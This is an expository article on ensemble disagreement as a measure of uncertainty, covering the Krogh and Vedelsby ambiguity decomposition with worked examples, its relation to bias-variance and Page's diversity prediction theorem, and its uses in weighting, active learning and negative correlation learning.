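# Ensemble disagreement as a measure of uncertainty: the Krogh and Vedelsby decomposition and its use in selecting and reviewing model outputs

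## What is an ensemble, and why look at its disagreement?

An ensemble is a set of predictors that answer the same question, and its disagreement is the spread among their answers. Machine learning researchers use this spread as a sign of uncertainty, largely because they can compute it without knowing the right answer. Krogh and Vedelsby's mid-1990s paper, *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derives an exact relation between the spread and the error of the predictors' average.

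In one test, Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small neural networks to imitate a square wave, a function that jumps back and forth between a high level and a low one. (A neural network is a model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples.) Each network trained on 160 of 200 random examples, with the other 40 held back for testing. Suppose the five networks return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 at one new input, and −0.8, 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.6 at another. These figures are made up, but the situation is typical. The averages are 1.0 and 0, and we can't tell how far off either is without knowing the wave's true values. But we can see that the outputs are close together at the first input and scattered at the second, so most people would trust the 1.0 more.

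### Members, averages and votes

An ensemble is a set of predictors, called members, that answer the same input. In the early 1990s, the members were mostly neural networks trained separately, from different random starting parameters or on different portions of the data. Krogh and Vedelsby suggest mixing networks of different layouts, or different types of model, to increase the disagreement. A present-day ensemble might consist of language models from several companies answering the same question.

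A single language model can also supply an ensemble. It produces text piece by piece, and the software usually picks each piece at random, according to probabilities that the model computes. Ten runs on one question may therefore yield ten different answers, and each answer counts as a member of the ensemble. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, mentions research that estimates uncertainty from the outputs of independent models or from those of one model.

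What an ensemble's spread measures depends on how its members were produced. Separately trained networks have different parameters, so their spread gives some idea of how the answers would vary with other training data or another random start. Ten samples from one language model all come from the same parameters, so their spread reflects only that model's own probabilities. If training has left the model with a high probability on a false answer, most of the ten samples will give that answer. Separately trained networks can also reach a wrong consensus, in which most or all members give the same wrong answer, for instance when they have learned from the same faulty data.

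When the answers are numbers, the usual way to combine them is a weighted average. Write Vᵢ(x) for the output of member i on the input x, and wᵢ for the weight of that member. The combined output of n members is then

V̄(x) = w₁V₁(x) + w₂V₂(x) + … + wₙVₙ(x),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. Krogh and Vedelsby think of a weight as the degree of belief in a network. Equal weights give the ordinary mean.

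Names and categories cannot be averaged, so they are combined by vote. In a plurality vote, the most frequent answer wins, even without a majority. If ten samples from a language model name the capital of Australia, and four say Canberra, three Sydney and three Melbourne, Canberra wins with a vote share of 0.4. Voting over samples from one language model is called self-consistency, and people often interpret the winning vote share as the model's confidence.

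The squared error measures how far a prediction is from the true value. On an input x it is (f(x) − V(x))², where f(x) is the true value and V(x) is the prediction. If the square wave is 1 where the five networks average 0, the average has a squared error of 1, while the member that returned 0.9 has a squared error of only 0.01. The generalization error is the mean squared error over all the inputs the predictor may receive, weighted by how often each occurs. This is the error that matters in use, because a network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on other inputs. Computing it exactly would require the true value at every input, so researchers estimate it on examples that they kept out of training.

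Those examples have to be labelled, meaning that each input comes with its right answer. An unlabelled example is an input alone. Labels tend to cost more than inputs, so a hospital may hold a hundred thousand scans but have a specialist's diagnosis for only a few hundred of them. Calculating error requires labels, but calculating disagreement doesn't, because it only compares the networks' outputs with each other. The hospital could therefore run five networks on every scan it owns and record where their outputs differ.

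### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be at fifty-fifty on both. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but even the best model of a fair coin can only give probabilities.

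Disagreement does not measure the two kinds of uncertainty equally well, and the difference depends largely on what the members output. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% but be very uncertain for lack of data. If five models that output probabilities all return 50%, they do not disagree, though rain is about as uncertain as it can be. If they return 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%, the average is 20% and the disagreement is large. In this setting, the spread reflects epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

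If a language model replies only "rain" or "no rain" and gives each a 50% probability, ten samples will contain about five of each. Somebody who sees only the replies cannot tell whether the model lacks information that exists or whether rain really is as likely as not.

Language adds a further source of spread. As *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out, a model may have the answer and still produce several valid responses, because the question is ambiguous or the reply can be correctly phrased in more than one way. A request for a good name for a cat has thousands of acceptable answers, so ten different ones don't indicate ignorance. As an example of epistemic uncertainty, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained mainly on English that has to work in a language with little training text. More text in that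 language would help, and according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), suitable examples in the prompt can also reduce epistemic uncertainty without retraining.

Even epistemic uncertainty shows up only partly in the spread. In *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) include both the variance of predictions around their mean and the bias, which is the gap between that mean and the truth. They write that ensemble methods mainly quantify the variance. Five networks of an unsuitable design may all err in the same direction by the same amount, and their spread will then be close to zero.

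The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on how the problem is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes of objects that overlap on one measurement, so that some objects seem impossible to classify with certainty. Adding a second measurement separates the classes and removes the uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the split as a modelling convention, not a property of the data. *The Origins of Stochasticity* calls it too crude for language models. The distinction still seems useful in practice because the remedies differ. An expert can correct a mistranslated word, but asking her to predict a coin toss would waste her time.

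### AUROC, a score for warning signals

Labelled examples can be used to test whether disagreement predicts errors. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). To draw the curve, one sets a threshold at each possible level of disagreement and plots the share of wrong outputs that reach it against the share of right outputs that reach it. The area under the curve is the probability that a random wrong output has a higher disagreement score than a random right one. Medical statisticians use the same definition with sick and healthy people in place of wrong and right outputs, as in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*.

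Take five outputs, in order of disagreement:

| Output | Disagreement | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | no |
| B | 0.6 | yes |
| C | 0.4 | no |
| D | 0.2 | yes |
| E | 0.1 | yes |

There are six ways to pair a wrong output with a right one. A scores above B, D and E. C scores above D and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. A perfect signal scores 1, and a signal unrelated to error scores about 0.5. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

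The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score in the table by ten leaves it unchanged, so it can't show whether a disagreement of 0.4 is large or where to set the alarm threshold. It also doesn't depend on how common errors are, which can be misleading. If one output in a thousand is wrong and the signal has the AUROC in the table, about 166 right outputs will, on average, be ahead of the wrong one in the queue.

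The meaning of an AUROC also depends on which two groups the signal is separating. Gillis and Trappenberg describe using it to measure how well a signal tells familiar inputs from inputs unlike the training data. A signal can do that well and still be poor at picking out wrong answers among familiar questions.

### What people want disagreement for

The simplest use of disagreement is to judge how far to trust a combined answer. An engineer who averages five forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand and gets 50 gigawatts wants to know whether that average is likely to be off by one gigawatt or by ten. For this purpose, the size of the spread in gigawatts matters, and a signal that only ranks forecasts from better to worse is not enough.

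Choosing among candidates, the complete outputs a language model gives in answer to a prompt, is a different problem. If a model has written five versions of a computer program, someone has to pick one to run. The spread of the whole set doesn't help by itself, because it is the same number for all five. Choosing requires a separate measure for each program, such as how many of the others produce the same result. It also requires at least one of the five to be good.

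Another decision is which outputs to have checked. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that one can often refuse or delay a decision, and they trace classifiers with this "reject option" back to 1970. Zhou and colleagues mention passing uncertain predictions to experts. Sending an output to a stronger model or a human instead of accepting it automatically is called escalation. Choosing what to escalate means comparing outputs across different questions. A reviewer with time to check twenty outputs out of a thousand needs the twenty that most deserve her attention, which depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do.

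An ensemble can choose the wrong answer and still be useful for review. Suppose seven out of ten samples give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. A plurality vote picks the wrong answer, but its vote share is only 0.7, so a rule that escalates anything below 0.8 would send the question to a reviewer. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the rule would not escalate it.

### Ensembles in the early 1990s

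Researchers were first interested in ensembles more as a way to improve accuracy than as a way to warn of errors. A network's training can end at quite different parameters depending on where it starts, so researchers commonly trained many networks, tested each on held-back examples, and kept only the best. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, used such tests to tune networks for classification, and proposed ensembles of similar networks to reduce the remaining error. Perrone and Cooper (1992), in *When Networks Disagree*, argued against keeping only the best network. The discarded networks contain useful information, and since the held-back examples are themselves a random selection, another network might well have done best on a different set. They proposed averaging the outputs of all the networks, which could differ in architecture, training method or data. Averaging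 the parameters would not work, because networks that behave alike can have very different parameters.

By December 1993 the topic filled a workshop at NIPS, a leading conference on neural networks. Most of the talks summarised in Perrone's *Putting It All Together* were about better predictions, but H. Thodberg of the Danish Meat Research Institute gave one titled "Error Bars on Predictions from Deviations among Committee Members". A method called query by committee was already using disagreement to select training examples for classifiers. Krogh and Vedelsby refer to the workshop at the start of their paper. They then remark that a combination of networks is useful only if the networks disagree on some inputs, since a million identical networks contain no more information than one, and their decomposition expresses this as an equation.

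## What does the Krogh and Vedelsby decomposition say?

For a single input x, the decomposition is

e(x) = ē(x) − a(x).

The ensemble error, e(x), is the squared error of the combined prediction. The average member error, ē(x), is the weighted mean of the members' own squared errors. The last term, a(x), is the weighted variance of the members around their mean, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity (the name has nothing to do with unclear wording). With Σ for a sum over all members, the definitions are

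e(x) = (f(x) − V̄(x))²

ē(x) = Σ wᵢ(f(x) − Vᵢ(x))²

a(x) = Σ wᵢ(Vᵢ(x) − V̄(x))².

Suppose three members with equal weights predict 3, 5 and 10, and the true value is 4. The mean prediction is 6, so the ensemble error is (4 − 6)² = 4. The other two quantities are averages over the members:

| Prediction | Squared distance from the truth, 4 | Squared distance from the mean, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9 |
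| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 36 | 16 |
| Average | 12.67 | 8.67 |

The average member error is 12.67, the ambiguity is 8.67, and the difference is 4, as it should be.

Krogh and Vedelsby presented the paper at the 1994 NIPS conference, but the proceedings appeared in 1995, so later authors cite it under either year.

### Why the equation holds

Krogh and Vedelsby leave the proof at "a little algebra". Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity*, write it out. The idea is to split each member's error into two steps, one from the truth to the mean and one from the mean to the member. Leaving out the (x) for brevity,

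f − Vᵢ = (f − V̄) − (Vᵢ − V̄).

Squaring both sides gives

(f − Vᵢ)² = (f − V̄)² + (Vᵢ − V̄)² − 2(f − V̄)(Vᵢ − V̄).

Now multiply by wᵢ and add up over the members. The factor f − V̄ is the same for every member, so it can stand outside the sums:

ē = (f − V̄)² Σwᵢ + Σwᵢ(Vᵢ − V̄)² − 2(f − V̄) Σwᵢ(Vᵢ − V̄).

The weights add up to one, so the first term is just (f − V̄)², the ensemble error. The second term is the ambiguity. The third is the cross term, and it vanishes because

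Σwᵢ(Vᵢ − V̄) = ΣwᵢVᵢ − V̄Σwᵢ = V̄ − V̄ = 0.

In the example, the members' deviations from their mean are −3, −1 and 4, which add up to zero. This leaves ē = e + a, and subtracting a from both sides gives the decomposition, e = ē − a.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the decomposition is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. If the three predictions are treated as the coordinates of one point, (3, 5, 10), that point forms a triangle with (6, 6, 6) for the mean and (4, 4, 4) for the truth. The triangle has a right angle at the mean, so the squared lengths of its two shorter sides add up to the squared length of the longest, 26 + 12 = 38. Dividing by three gives 8.67 + 4 = 12.67.

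### What the proof needs

The proof relies on the weights summing to 1 in two places, the first term and the cross term. If each of the three members had a weight of ½, the weights would sum to 1.5, the combined output would be 9 and its squared error would be 25. The weighted member errors would add up to 19 and the weighted spread to 26.5, so the formula would give −7.5, which is impossible for a squared error.

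The decomposition also holds for unequal weights, provided that the combined prediction, the average member error and the ambiguity all use the same weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the combined prediction is 4.5, the average member error is 4.5 and the ambiguity is 4.25. The average member error minus the ambiguity is 0.25, which is the squared error of the combined prediction. The algebra also allows negative weights, but then the ambiguity could be negative and would no longer measure spread.

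The decomposition also requires the combined prediction to be the weighted mean. The median of 3, 5 and 10 is 5, with a squared error of 1. The average squared distance of the members from 5 is 9.67, and subtracting that from their average squared error of 12.67 gives 3, not 1. The cross term accounts for the extra 2, since the deviations from the median don't add up to zero. The median does better than the mean here, so a combination rule that doesn't satisfy the equation is not necessarily bad, but its performance needs a different explanation. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often cite the decomposition as the reason all ensembles work, when it covers only squared error and the arithmetic mean, and not, for example, a plurality vote. Some other measures of error have similar equations.

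The proof makes no assumptions about the target, and Audhkhasi and colleagues state the result for any real number in place of f, whether or not that number is the true value. If the true value in the example were 100 instead of 4, the ensemble error would be 8,836 and the average member error 8,844.67. The difference would still be 8.67, because the ambiguity doesn't depend on the target.

The equation therefore holds for noisy labels too. Suppose each recorded label is the true value plus a random measurement error that averages zero and is unrelated to the members' predictions. The noise then adds the same amount, on average, to the ensemble error and to the average member error, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other and does not affect the ambiguity. This is why, as noted earlier, the spread of numerical predictions does not reflect aleatoric uncertainty.

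### From one input to all inputs

So far, everything concerns one input. Averaging each term over all possible inputs gives

E = Ē − A.

E is the generalization error of the ensemble, Ē is the weighted mean of the members' generalization errors, and A is the average ambiguity. Suppose there are only two inputs, equally common, and the first is the input in the example. On the second, all three members predict 7 and the truth is 9, so the ensemble error and the average member error are both 4 and the ambiguity is 0. Then Ē is 8.33, A is 4.33 and E is 4. The ensemble error is the same on both inputs, though the members disagree widely on the first and not at all on the second.

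Since a variance cannot be negative, E can never be larger than Ē. Krogh and Vedelsby write that the ensemble's error is always smaller than the average, but the two are equal if the members agree on every input. The guarantee only concerns the average member. In the example, two of the three members have a squared error of 1 and the ensemble has 4, so a member picked at random would beat the ensemble two times out of three. Picking at random is still worse on average, because the third member's answer, 10, has a squared error of 36.

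The guarantee also doesn't show which member is best. If we knew that the members predicting 3 and 5 were reliable, we would do better to use only those two, whose mean is exactly 4. But finding out which members are reliable takes labelled examples or other evidence.

The ambiguity, by contrast, requires no labels. Another way to write it makes this plain:

a = Σ wᵢwⱼ(Vᵢ − Vⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over every pair of members, each pair counted once. In the example, the pairs differ by 2, 5 and 7, so the sum of squares is 78. Each product of weights is one ninth, which gives 8.67 again. Only differences between members enter this formula. As Krogh and Vedelsby put it, all the correlations between the networks are in A, while Ē depends only on how each network performs by itself.

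The hospital mentioned earlier could estimate A from all of its scans, but it could estimate Ē only from the few hundred with a diagnosis. A very precise estimate of A does not make up for a poor estimate of Ē, because any mistake in Ē shifts E by the same amount.

If the hospital has kept some labelled scans out of the training of every network, it can test the ensemble on them directly, without estimating the two terms separately. When labels are scarce, though, it may prefer to hold back different scans for different networks, so that each scan is new to one network but used to train the rest. It can then test each network on its own held-back scans, average the results to estimate Ē, and subtract A to estimate the ensemble's error. Krogh and Vedelsby did this in their square-wave experiments.

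### How it differs from bias and variance

Statistics has an older and better-known equation with a similar form, the bias-variance decomposition. It concerns a single model and the training data that the model happened to get. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training a fresh model on each. At any given input, the bias is the gap between the models' mean prediction and the true value, and the variance is the spread around that mean. The expected squared error of one model is then

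bias² + variance,

plus a term for noise if the labels are noisy. Wood and colleagues attribute this three-part version to a 1992 paper by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat.

The algebra is the same as before. The difference, which Krogh and Vedelsby point out themselves, is in what the averages run over:

| | Krogh and Vedelsby | Bias and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average over | the members at hand | all training sets that might have been drawn |
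| Squared distance from the mean prediction to the truth | ensemble error | bias² |
| Spread around the mean prediction | ambiguity | variance |
| Average squared error | average member error | expected error of one model |

An engineer with five trained networks can calculate their ambiguity on any input. Variance is measured across training sets, and she has only one, so she can only estimate it by retraining on random portions of her data. The Krogh and Vedelsby decomposition needs no such estimate and is exact for her five networks, however she obtained them.

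The table also shows why variance seems harmful in one equation and helpful in the other. Variance adds to the error of a single model. In an ensemble, the spread adds to the average member error in the same way, but taking the mean of the members' outputs removes it. Taking the mean cannot remove an error that the members share. Krogh and Vedelsby observe that a strongly biased ensemble has little ambiguity, so its error is only slightly lower than the average error of its members.

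Ueda and Nakano brought the two equations together in 1996 by asking what error an ensemble can expect over all possible training sets. For n members with equal weights, the answer is

bias² + variance/n + (1 − 1/n) × covariance,

where each term is an average over the members and the covariance measures how far two members tend to err in the same direction. Suppose each of five networks has a variance of 10. If their errors are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the variance contributes only 2 to the ensemble's error. If the covariance is 5, the last two terms add up to 6. If the five networks are identical, the covariance is 10, the terms add up to 10, and the ensemble is no better than one network. The bias is the same in all three cases.

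### Page's theorem about crowds

The same equation is well known outside machine learning as the "diversity prediction theorem". Scott Page, who applies it to people guessing a number, states it in *Leveraging Diversity* as "Crowd Error = Average Error − Diversity". Crowd error is the ensemble error, average error is the average member error, and diversity is the ambiguity with equal weights.

One of his examples is the set of guesses at a steer's weight that the statistician Francis Galton analysed. Page gives the numbers as 0.6 = 2,956.0 − 2,955.4. The mean guess was less than a pound off, while a typical individual was off by about 54 pounds. But the equation doesn't explain why the guesses centred on the right weight. If the guesses had the same spread around a mean that was 100 pounds off, the diversity would still be 2,955.4. The crowd error would be 10,000 and the average error 12,955.4,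 and the equation would still hold.

Page also uses the equation to explain the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. One team had 107 models, the best of which improved on Netflix's own system by 6.8%. Combining the models raised the improvement to 8.4%. The decomposition only guarantees that an average of models will do at least as well as those models do on average, so it can't by itself explain why the combination beat the best of the 107. That also depended on how the models' errors were related and how the team combined the models.

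People sometimes misread the theorem as proof that diversity beats ability, partly because Page and Lu Hong have a separate theorem with that message, about groups that solve problems by taking turns to improve a solution. In a simulation that Page describes, 20 randomly chosen problem solvers almost always outperformed the 20 best. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls the arguments in this work "fundamentally flawed". Romaniega argues that the assumptions of Hong and Page's theorem nearly contain its conclusion. They are that nobody ever makes a solution worse, somebody can always improve an imperfect one, and the best individual sometimes fails. These objections don't affect the decomposition, which has no turn-taking and assumes nothing about how the predictions were made.

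The decomposition doesn't show that diversity beats ability either. It would be easy to think that, since diversity has a minus sign in front of it, more diversity must mean less error. But the average error and the diversity both depend on the same predictions, so changing one usually changes the other. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) gives the correct version: the more diverse of two sets of answers has the more accurate mean if both sets have the same average error. The example of 3, 5 and 10, with a true value of 4, shows what can happen otherwise:

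| Predictions | Mean | Average member error | Ambiguity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 10 | 6 | 12.67 | 8.67 | 4 |
| 3, −1, 10 | 4 | 20.67 | 20.67 | 0 |
| 3, 5, 16 | 8 | 48.67 | 32.67 | 16 |

Changing the 5 to −1 increases the ambiguity and removes the ensemble error, because the low guess offsets the high one. Changing the 10 to 16 also increases the ambiguity but quadruples the ensemble error. Romaniega gives a similar example with two predictions, in which the diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error of the mean rises more than fortyfold.

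Romaniega also quotes a lecture in which Page says that a crowd can only go badly wrong if its members are wrong on average and also think alike. The members do have to be wrong on average, but they don't have to think alike. In the table, the predictions 3, 5 and 16 have both the largest ensemble error and the largest ambiguity. A crowd is badly wrong when its average error exceeds its diversity by a lot, however large the diversity is. Page seems to know this, since he writes in *The Diversity Bonus*, as Romaniega acknowledges, that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

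Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to drawing any lesson about reasoning from the equation. His essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, first published in April 2007 as *The Error of Crowds*, calls it a tautology that would hold even if one treated the brightness of fireflies as a set of estimates. He also shows that averaging can make things worse when the penalty is not the squared error. In his example, a professor tells the students that they have all missed the answer in the same direction, and that each will lose marks equal to the square root of their error. If two students are off by 1 and 9, they lose 1 and 3 marks, or 2 on average. If both hand in the mean of their answers, they are off by 5 and lose about 2.24 marks each. Yudkowsky still thinks the students would be wise to talk the problem over, because one of them might find the mistake they have all made, which averaging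 cannot do.

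## How has the decomposition been used with neural networks?

Krogh and Vedelsby used the decomposition to decide which examples each network should train on, how much weight each network should get in the average, and which new inputs were worth labelling. Later researchers built the ambiguity into training, rewarding each network for disagreeing with the others. This often helped small networks but did more harm than good with large ones.

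### Holding back different examples

Since E = Ē − A, an ensemble improves when its members disagree more, provided they don't get worse individually. One way to make networks disagree is to train them on different examples. But each network then has fewer examples to learn from, so its own error tends to rise. Krogh and Vedelsby conjectured that if the right number of examples were held back from each network, the ambiguity would rise by more than the average member error.

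Krogh and Vedelsby tested this on the square wave, using five networks with 20 hidden units each (values a network computes between input and output). From 200 random examples, they held back K from each network's training, with as little overlap as possible between the held-back sets. At K = 40, the five held-back sets cover all 200 examples without overlap. They weighted the networks equally, averaged the results over 12 runs, and measured the true error on 1,000 random inputs.

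The ensemble's error was the same whether each network trained on all 200 examples or had 40 of them held back. Krogh and Vedelsby count this as support for a weaker form of their conjecture, since the ensemble did no worse although each network had a fifth fewer examples. They add that in other set-ups the curve of error against K, the number of examples held back, took "almost any form", with the error sometimes higher at K = 0 than at K = 40 and sometimes lower.

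The result also depends on which runs they counted. They kept only ensembles in which at least four of the five networks converged, meaning that training settled on a solution. When no examples were held back, none of the five converged in about half the runs, which seldom happened when some were held back. If they had kept every run, holding back examples would have looked much better. They conclude that it is still unclear when the method lowers the error.

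Krogh and Vedelsby also used the held-back examples to estimate the ensemble's error in the way described earlier, and the estimate agreed well with the error on the 1,000 inputs.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are a reasonable default, but a network with a large error probably deserves less weight, and so does one that duplicates the others. Krogh and Vedelsby proposed choosing the weights that minimise the estimated error of the ensemble. Written out in terms of the weights, that error is

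E = Σ wᵢEᵢ − Σ wᵢCᵢᵢ + Σ wᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ,

where Eᵢ is the generalization error of network i, Cᵢⱼ is the average product of the outputs of networks i and j over all inputs, and the last sum runs over every i and j. The last two terms together are −A. Estimating the C terms requires no labels, so only the Eᵢ have to come from labelled examples. The last term multiplies weights together, which makes this a quadratic optimisation problem, and standard software can solve it under the conditions that no weight is negative and the weights add up to one.

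At the best weights, Eᵢ − Aᵢ equals the ensemble's error for every network with a positive weight. Aᵢ is the average squared distance of network i from the ensemble's output. Krogh and Vedelsby leave out the calculation, but if one of these networks had a lower Eᵢ − Aᵢ than another, shifting a little weight to it from the other would reduce the ensemble's error, so the weights couldn't have been the best.

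Suppose two networks have errors of 4 and 6, and their outputs differ by 10 in mean square. With equal weights, the average member error is 5, the ambiguity is 2.5 and the ensemble error is 2.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The networks' individual ambiguities Aᵢ are then 1.6 and 3.6, so Eᵢ − Aᵢ is 2.4 for both, and the ensemble error falls to 2.4. The worse network still gets a weight of 0.4 because its outputs differ so much from those of the better one. If their outputs differed by only 1 in mean square, the best weight for the second network would be zero.

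On the square wave, optimised weights gave a lower error than equal weights, and Krogh and Vedelsby call the improvement "quite convincing". It would have been larger if they had known the Eᵢ exactly, but they had to estimate them from the held-back examples, and any mistake in those estimates carries over into the weights. In a later paper, Krogh and the physicist Peter Sollich warn that choosing the weights to minimise the estimated error biases that estimate, though they expect the bias to be small for large ensembles.

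### Choosing what to label next

In active learning, the learning program picks the examples it will train on, which is useful when each label requires an expensive measurement. Krogh and Vedelsby based their active learning method on query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky had introduced in 1992 for classification. The committee is a set of classifiers that all fit the labels collected so far but disagree on other inputs. The next input to label is one on which the committee is as evenly split as possible.

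Suppose an engineer wants to know the current at which a type of fuse blows. She has found that it survives 10 amps and blows at 20. Four classifiers fit these results, with limits of 12, 14, 17 and 19 amps. A test at 5 amps would waste a fuse, because all four predict that it will survive. At 15 amps, two predict that it will blow and two that it won't, so either result rules out two of the classifiers. She can then replace the two wrong ones with new classifiers that fit all the results, and test again at a current where the four disagree.

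Networks that output numbers have no votes to count, so Krogh and Vedelsby used the ambiguity instead. They assumed that the inputs with the largest errors are the most useful to label. The errors are unknown before labelling, but since e = ē − a and a squared error can't be negative, the average member error at any input is at least as large as the ambiguity there. The networks are therefore doing badly on average wherever the ambiguity is high. Low ambiguity doesn't show that they are doing well, because they may share a mistake.

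Krogh and Vedelsby tested active learning by training five networks on a square wave between −2 and 2, starting with one example and adding one at a time, up to about 50. In the active runs, they drew 800 random inputs at each step and labelled the one with the largest ambiguity, while in the passive runs they labelled a random input. They made 40 runs of each kind for each training-set size. Active learning gave a significantly lower error, and its results varied less from run to run.

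The square wave is a favourable test. It is flat almost everywhere, so once a network has learned the flat parts, only examples near the jumps are useful, and random sampling mostly misses them. The labels also had no noise. With very noisy labels, the errors may be largest where the measurements are unreliable, and the networks would learn less from more examples there.

### How overfitting can help an ensemble

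A model overfits when it matches the random noise in its training examples along with the underlying pattern. Sollich and Krogh showed in *Learning with ensembles* that overfitting, though a fault in a single model, can be an advantage in the members of an ensemble.

They studied models simple enough to solve exactly, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The usual protection against overfitting is weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. With too little weight decay the model fits the noise, and with too much it misses part of the pattern. For a single model of this type, the best weight decay equals the variance of the noise in the labels.

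Take one of their cases, with as many examples as parameters, a noise variance of 0.2 and a weight decay of only 0.05, so that each model overfits. Their formulas give these errors for a very large ensemble, leaving out the noise in the labels themselves:

| Each model trains on | Average member error | Ambiguity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| all the examples | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| a random 73% | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

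Models trained on the same examples are identical here, so averaging them doesn't help. Training each model on a random subset makes every model worse, but each one fits different noise, and averaging cancels much of it. Krogh and Vedelsby had looked for this effect but had not clearly found it.

No choice of subset size would bring the ensemble's error below 0.36, and a single model trained on all the examples with a weight decay of 0.2 also has an error of 0.36. The ensemble therefore makes up for a badly chosen weight decay but does no better than a single model with a well-chosen one. The ensemble is still useful when the noise level in the labels is unknown, because testing each model on the examples left out of its training can identify a good subset size.

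The result requires a large ensemble, a weight decay below the noise variance, and training sets of the right size. If the weight decay in this case were 0.3, holding back examples would only raise the error. Randomness in training also matters, because real networks end up with different parameters each time they are trained. Sollich and Krogh imitated this randomness by adding noise to the training of ten models. When the noise was large, the models already disagreed enough, and smaller training sets made the ensemble worse. The ensemble could still do much better than the best single model with the same training noise, because averaging removed most of the noise.

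Sollich and Krogh derive exact results only for linear networks, but they expect most of their conclusions to hold, at least roughly, for nonlinear networks.

### Why more ambiguity usually means worse members

The formula of Ueda and Nakano from the previous section shows when a gain in ambiguity is worth its price. Take n networks of the same design, with equal weights and no noise in the labels. Each has a variance of v across possible training sets, and any two have a covariance of c. The expected values are then

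average member error = bias² + v

ambiguity = (1 − 1/n)(v − c)

ensemble error = bias² + v/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

The third line is Ueda and Nakano's formula, and it is also the first line minus the second. There are two ways to raise the ambiguity, raising v or lowering c, and they have opposite effects on the ensemble. For five networks:

| | v | c | Average member error | Ambiguity | Ensemble error |
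|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 5 | bias² + 10 | 4 | bias² + 6 |
| After raising v | 15 | 5 | bias² + 15 | 8 | bias² + 7 |
| After lowering c | 10 | 0 | bias² + 10 | 8 | bias² + 2 |

Both changes double the ambiguity, so someone who looked only at the ambiguity could not tell them apart. More variance makes the ensemble slightly worse, because the average member error rises by 5 and the ambiguity by only 4. Less covariance makes the ensemble much better without increasing the members' errors.

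Lowering the covariance without raising the variance or bias of each network is difficult. The networks learn the same function from the same data, so they tend to make similar mistakes. The easy ways of making them differ, such as smaller training sets or less weight decay, also tend to make each network worse. In Sollich and Krogh's example, the random subsets left the variance almost unchanged at about 0.42 but raised the squared bias from 0.04 to 0.13. The ensemble still improved because the covariance fell from 0.43 to 0.23, which was more than the squared bias rose.

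Accurate networks also can't disagree much, because the ambiguity can never be larger than the average member error. Networks with an average squared error of 2, for example, can't have an ambiguity of 3. If the ambiguity is already close to that limit, it can't rise much further unless the networks become less accurate on average. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) therefore describes the best level of diversity as a trade-off between bias, variance and covariance.

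### Training networks to disagree

Negative correlation learning tries to manage this trade-off during training. It is a method from evolutionary computation, a field that develops programs by variation and selection. All the networks train at the same time, and each has a penalty added to its squared error. The penalty for network i on one example is

(Vᵢ − V̄) × Σ(Vⱼ − V̄),

where the sum runs over all the other networks, and a number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example with predictions of 3, 5 and 10, the deviations from the mean were −3, −1 and 4. The penalty for the third member is 4 × (−3 − 1) = −16. A negative penalty is really a reward, and the third member gets the largest one because it is furthest from the mean.

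Brown and Wyatt (2003), in *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods*, traced the method back to Krogh and Vedelsby's equation. The inventors of the method had treated the mean as fixed while they adjusted a single network, although the mean moves whenever one of the networks does. Brown and Wyatt dropped that assumption. The link to the decomposition comes from the fact that the deviations add up to zero. The other members' deviations must then sum to −(Vᵢ − V̄), so the penalty is always −(Vᵢ − V̄)². With equal weights, the average over all the networks of squared error plus λ times the penalty is

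ē − λa = (1 − λ)ē + λe.

The right-hand side follows from replacing a with ē − e. At λ = 0, only the average member error counts, and each network trains independently. At λ = 1, only the ensemble error counts, and the members don't have to be individually accurate. Five networks with 20 hidden units each then train like one network with 100. Values in between weight both errors.

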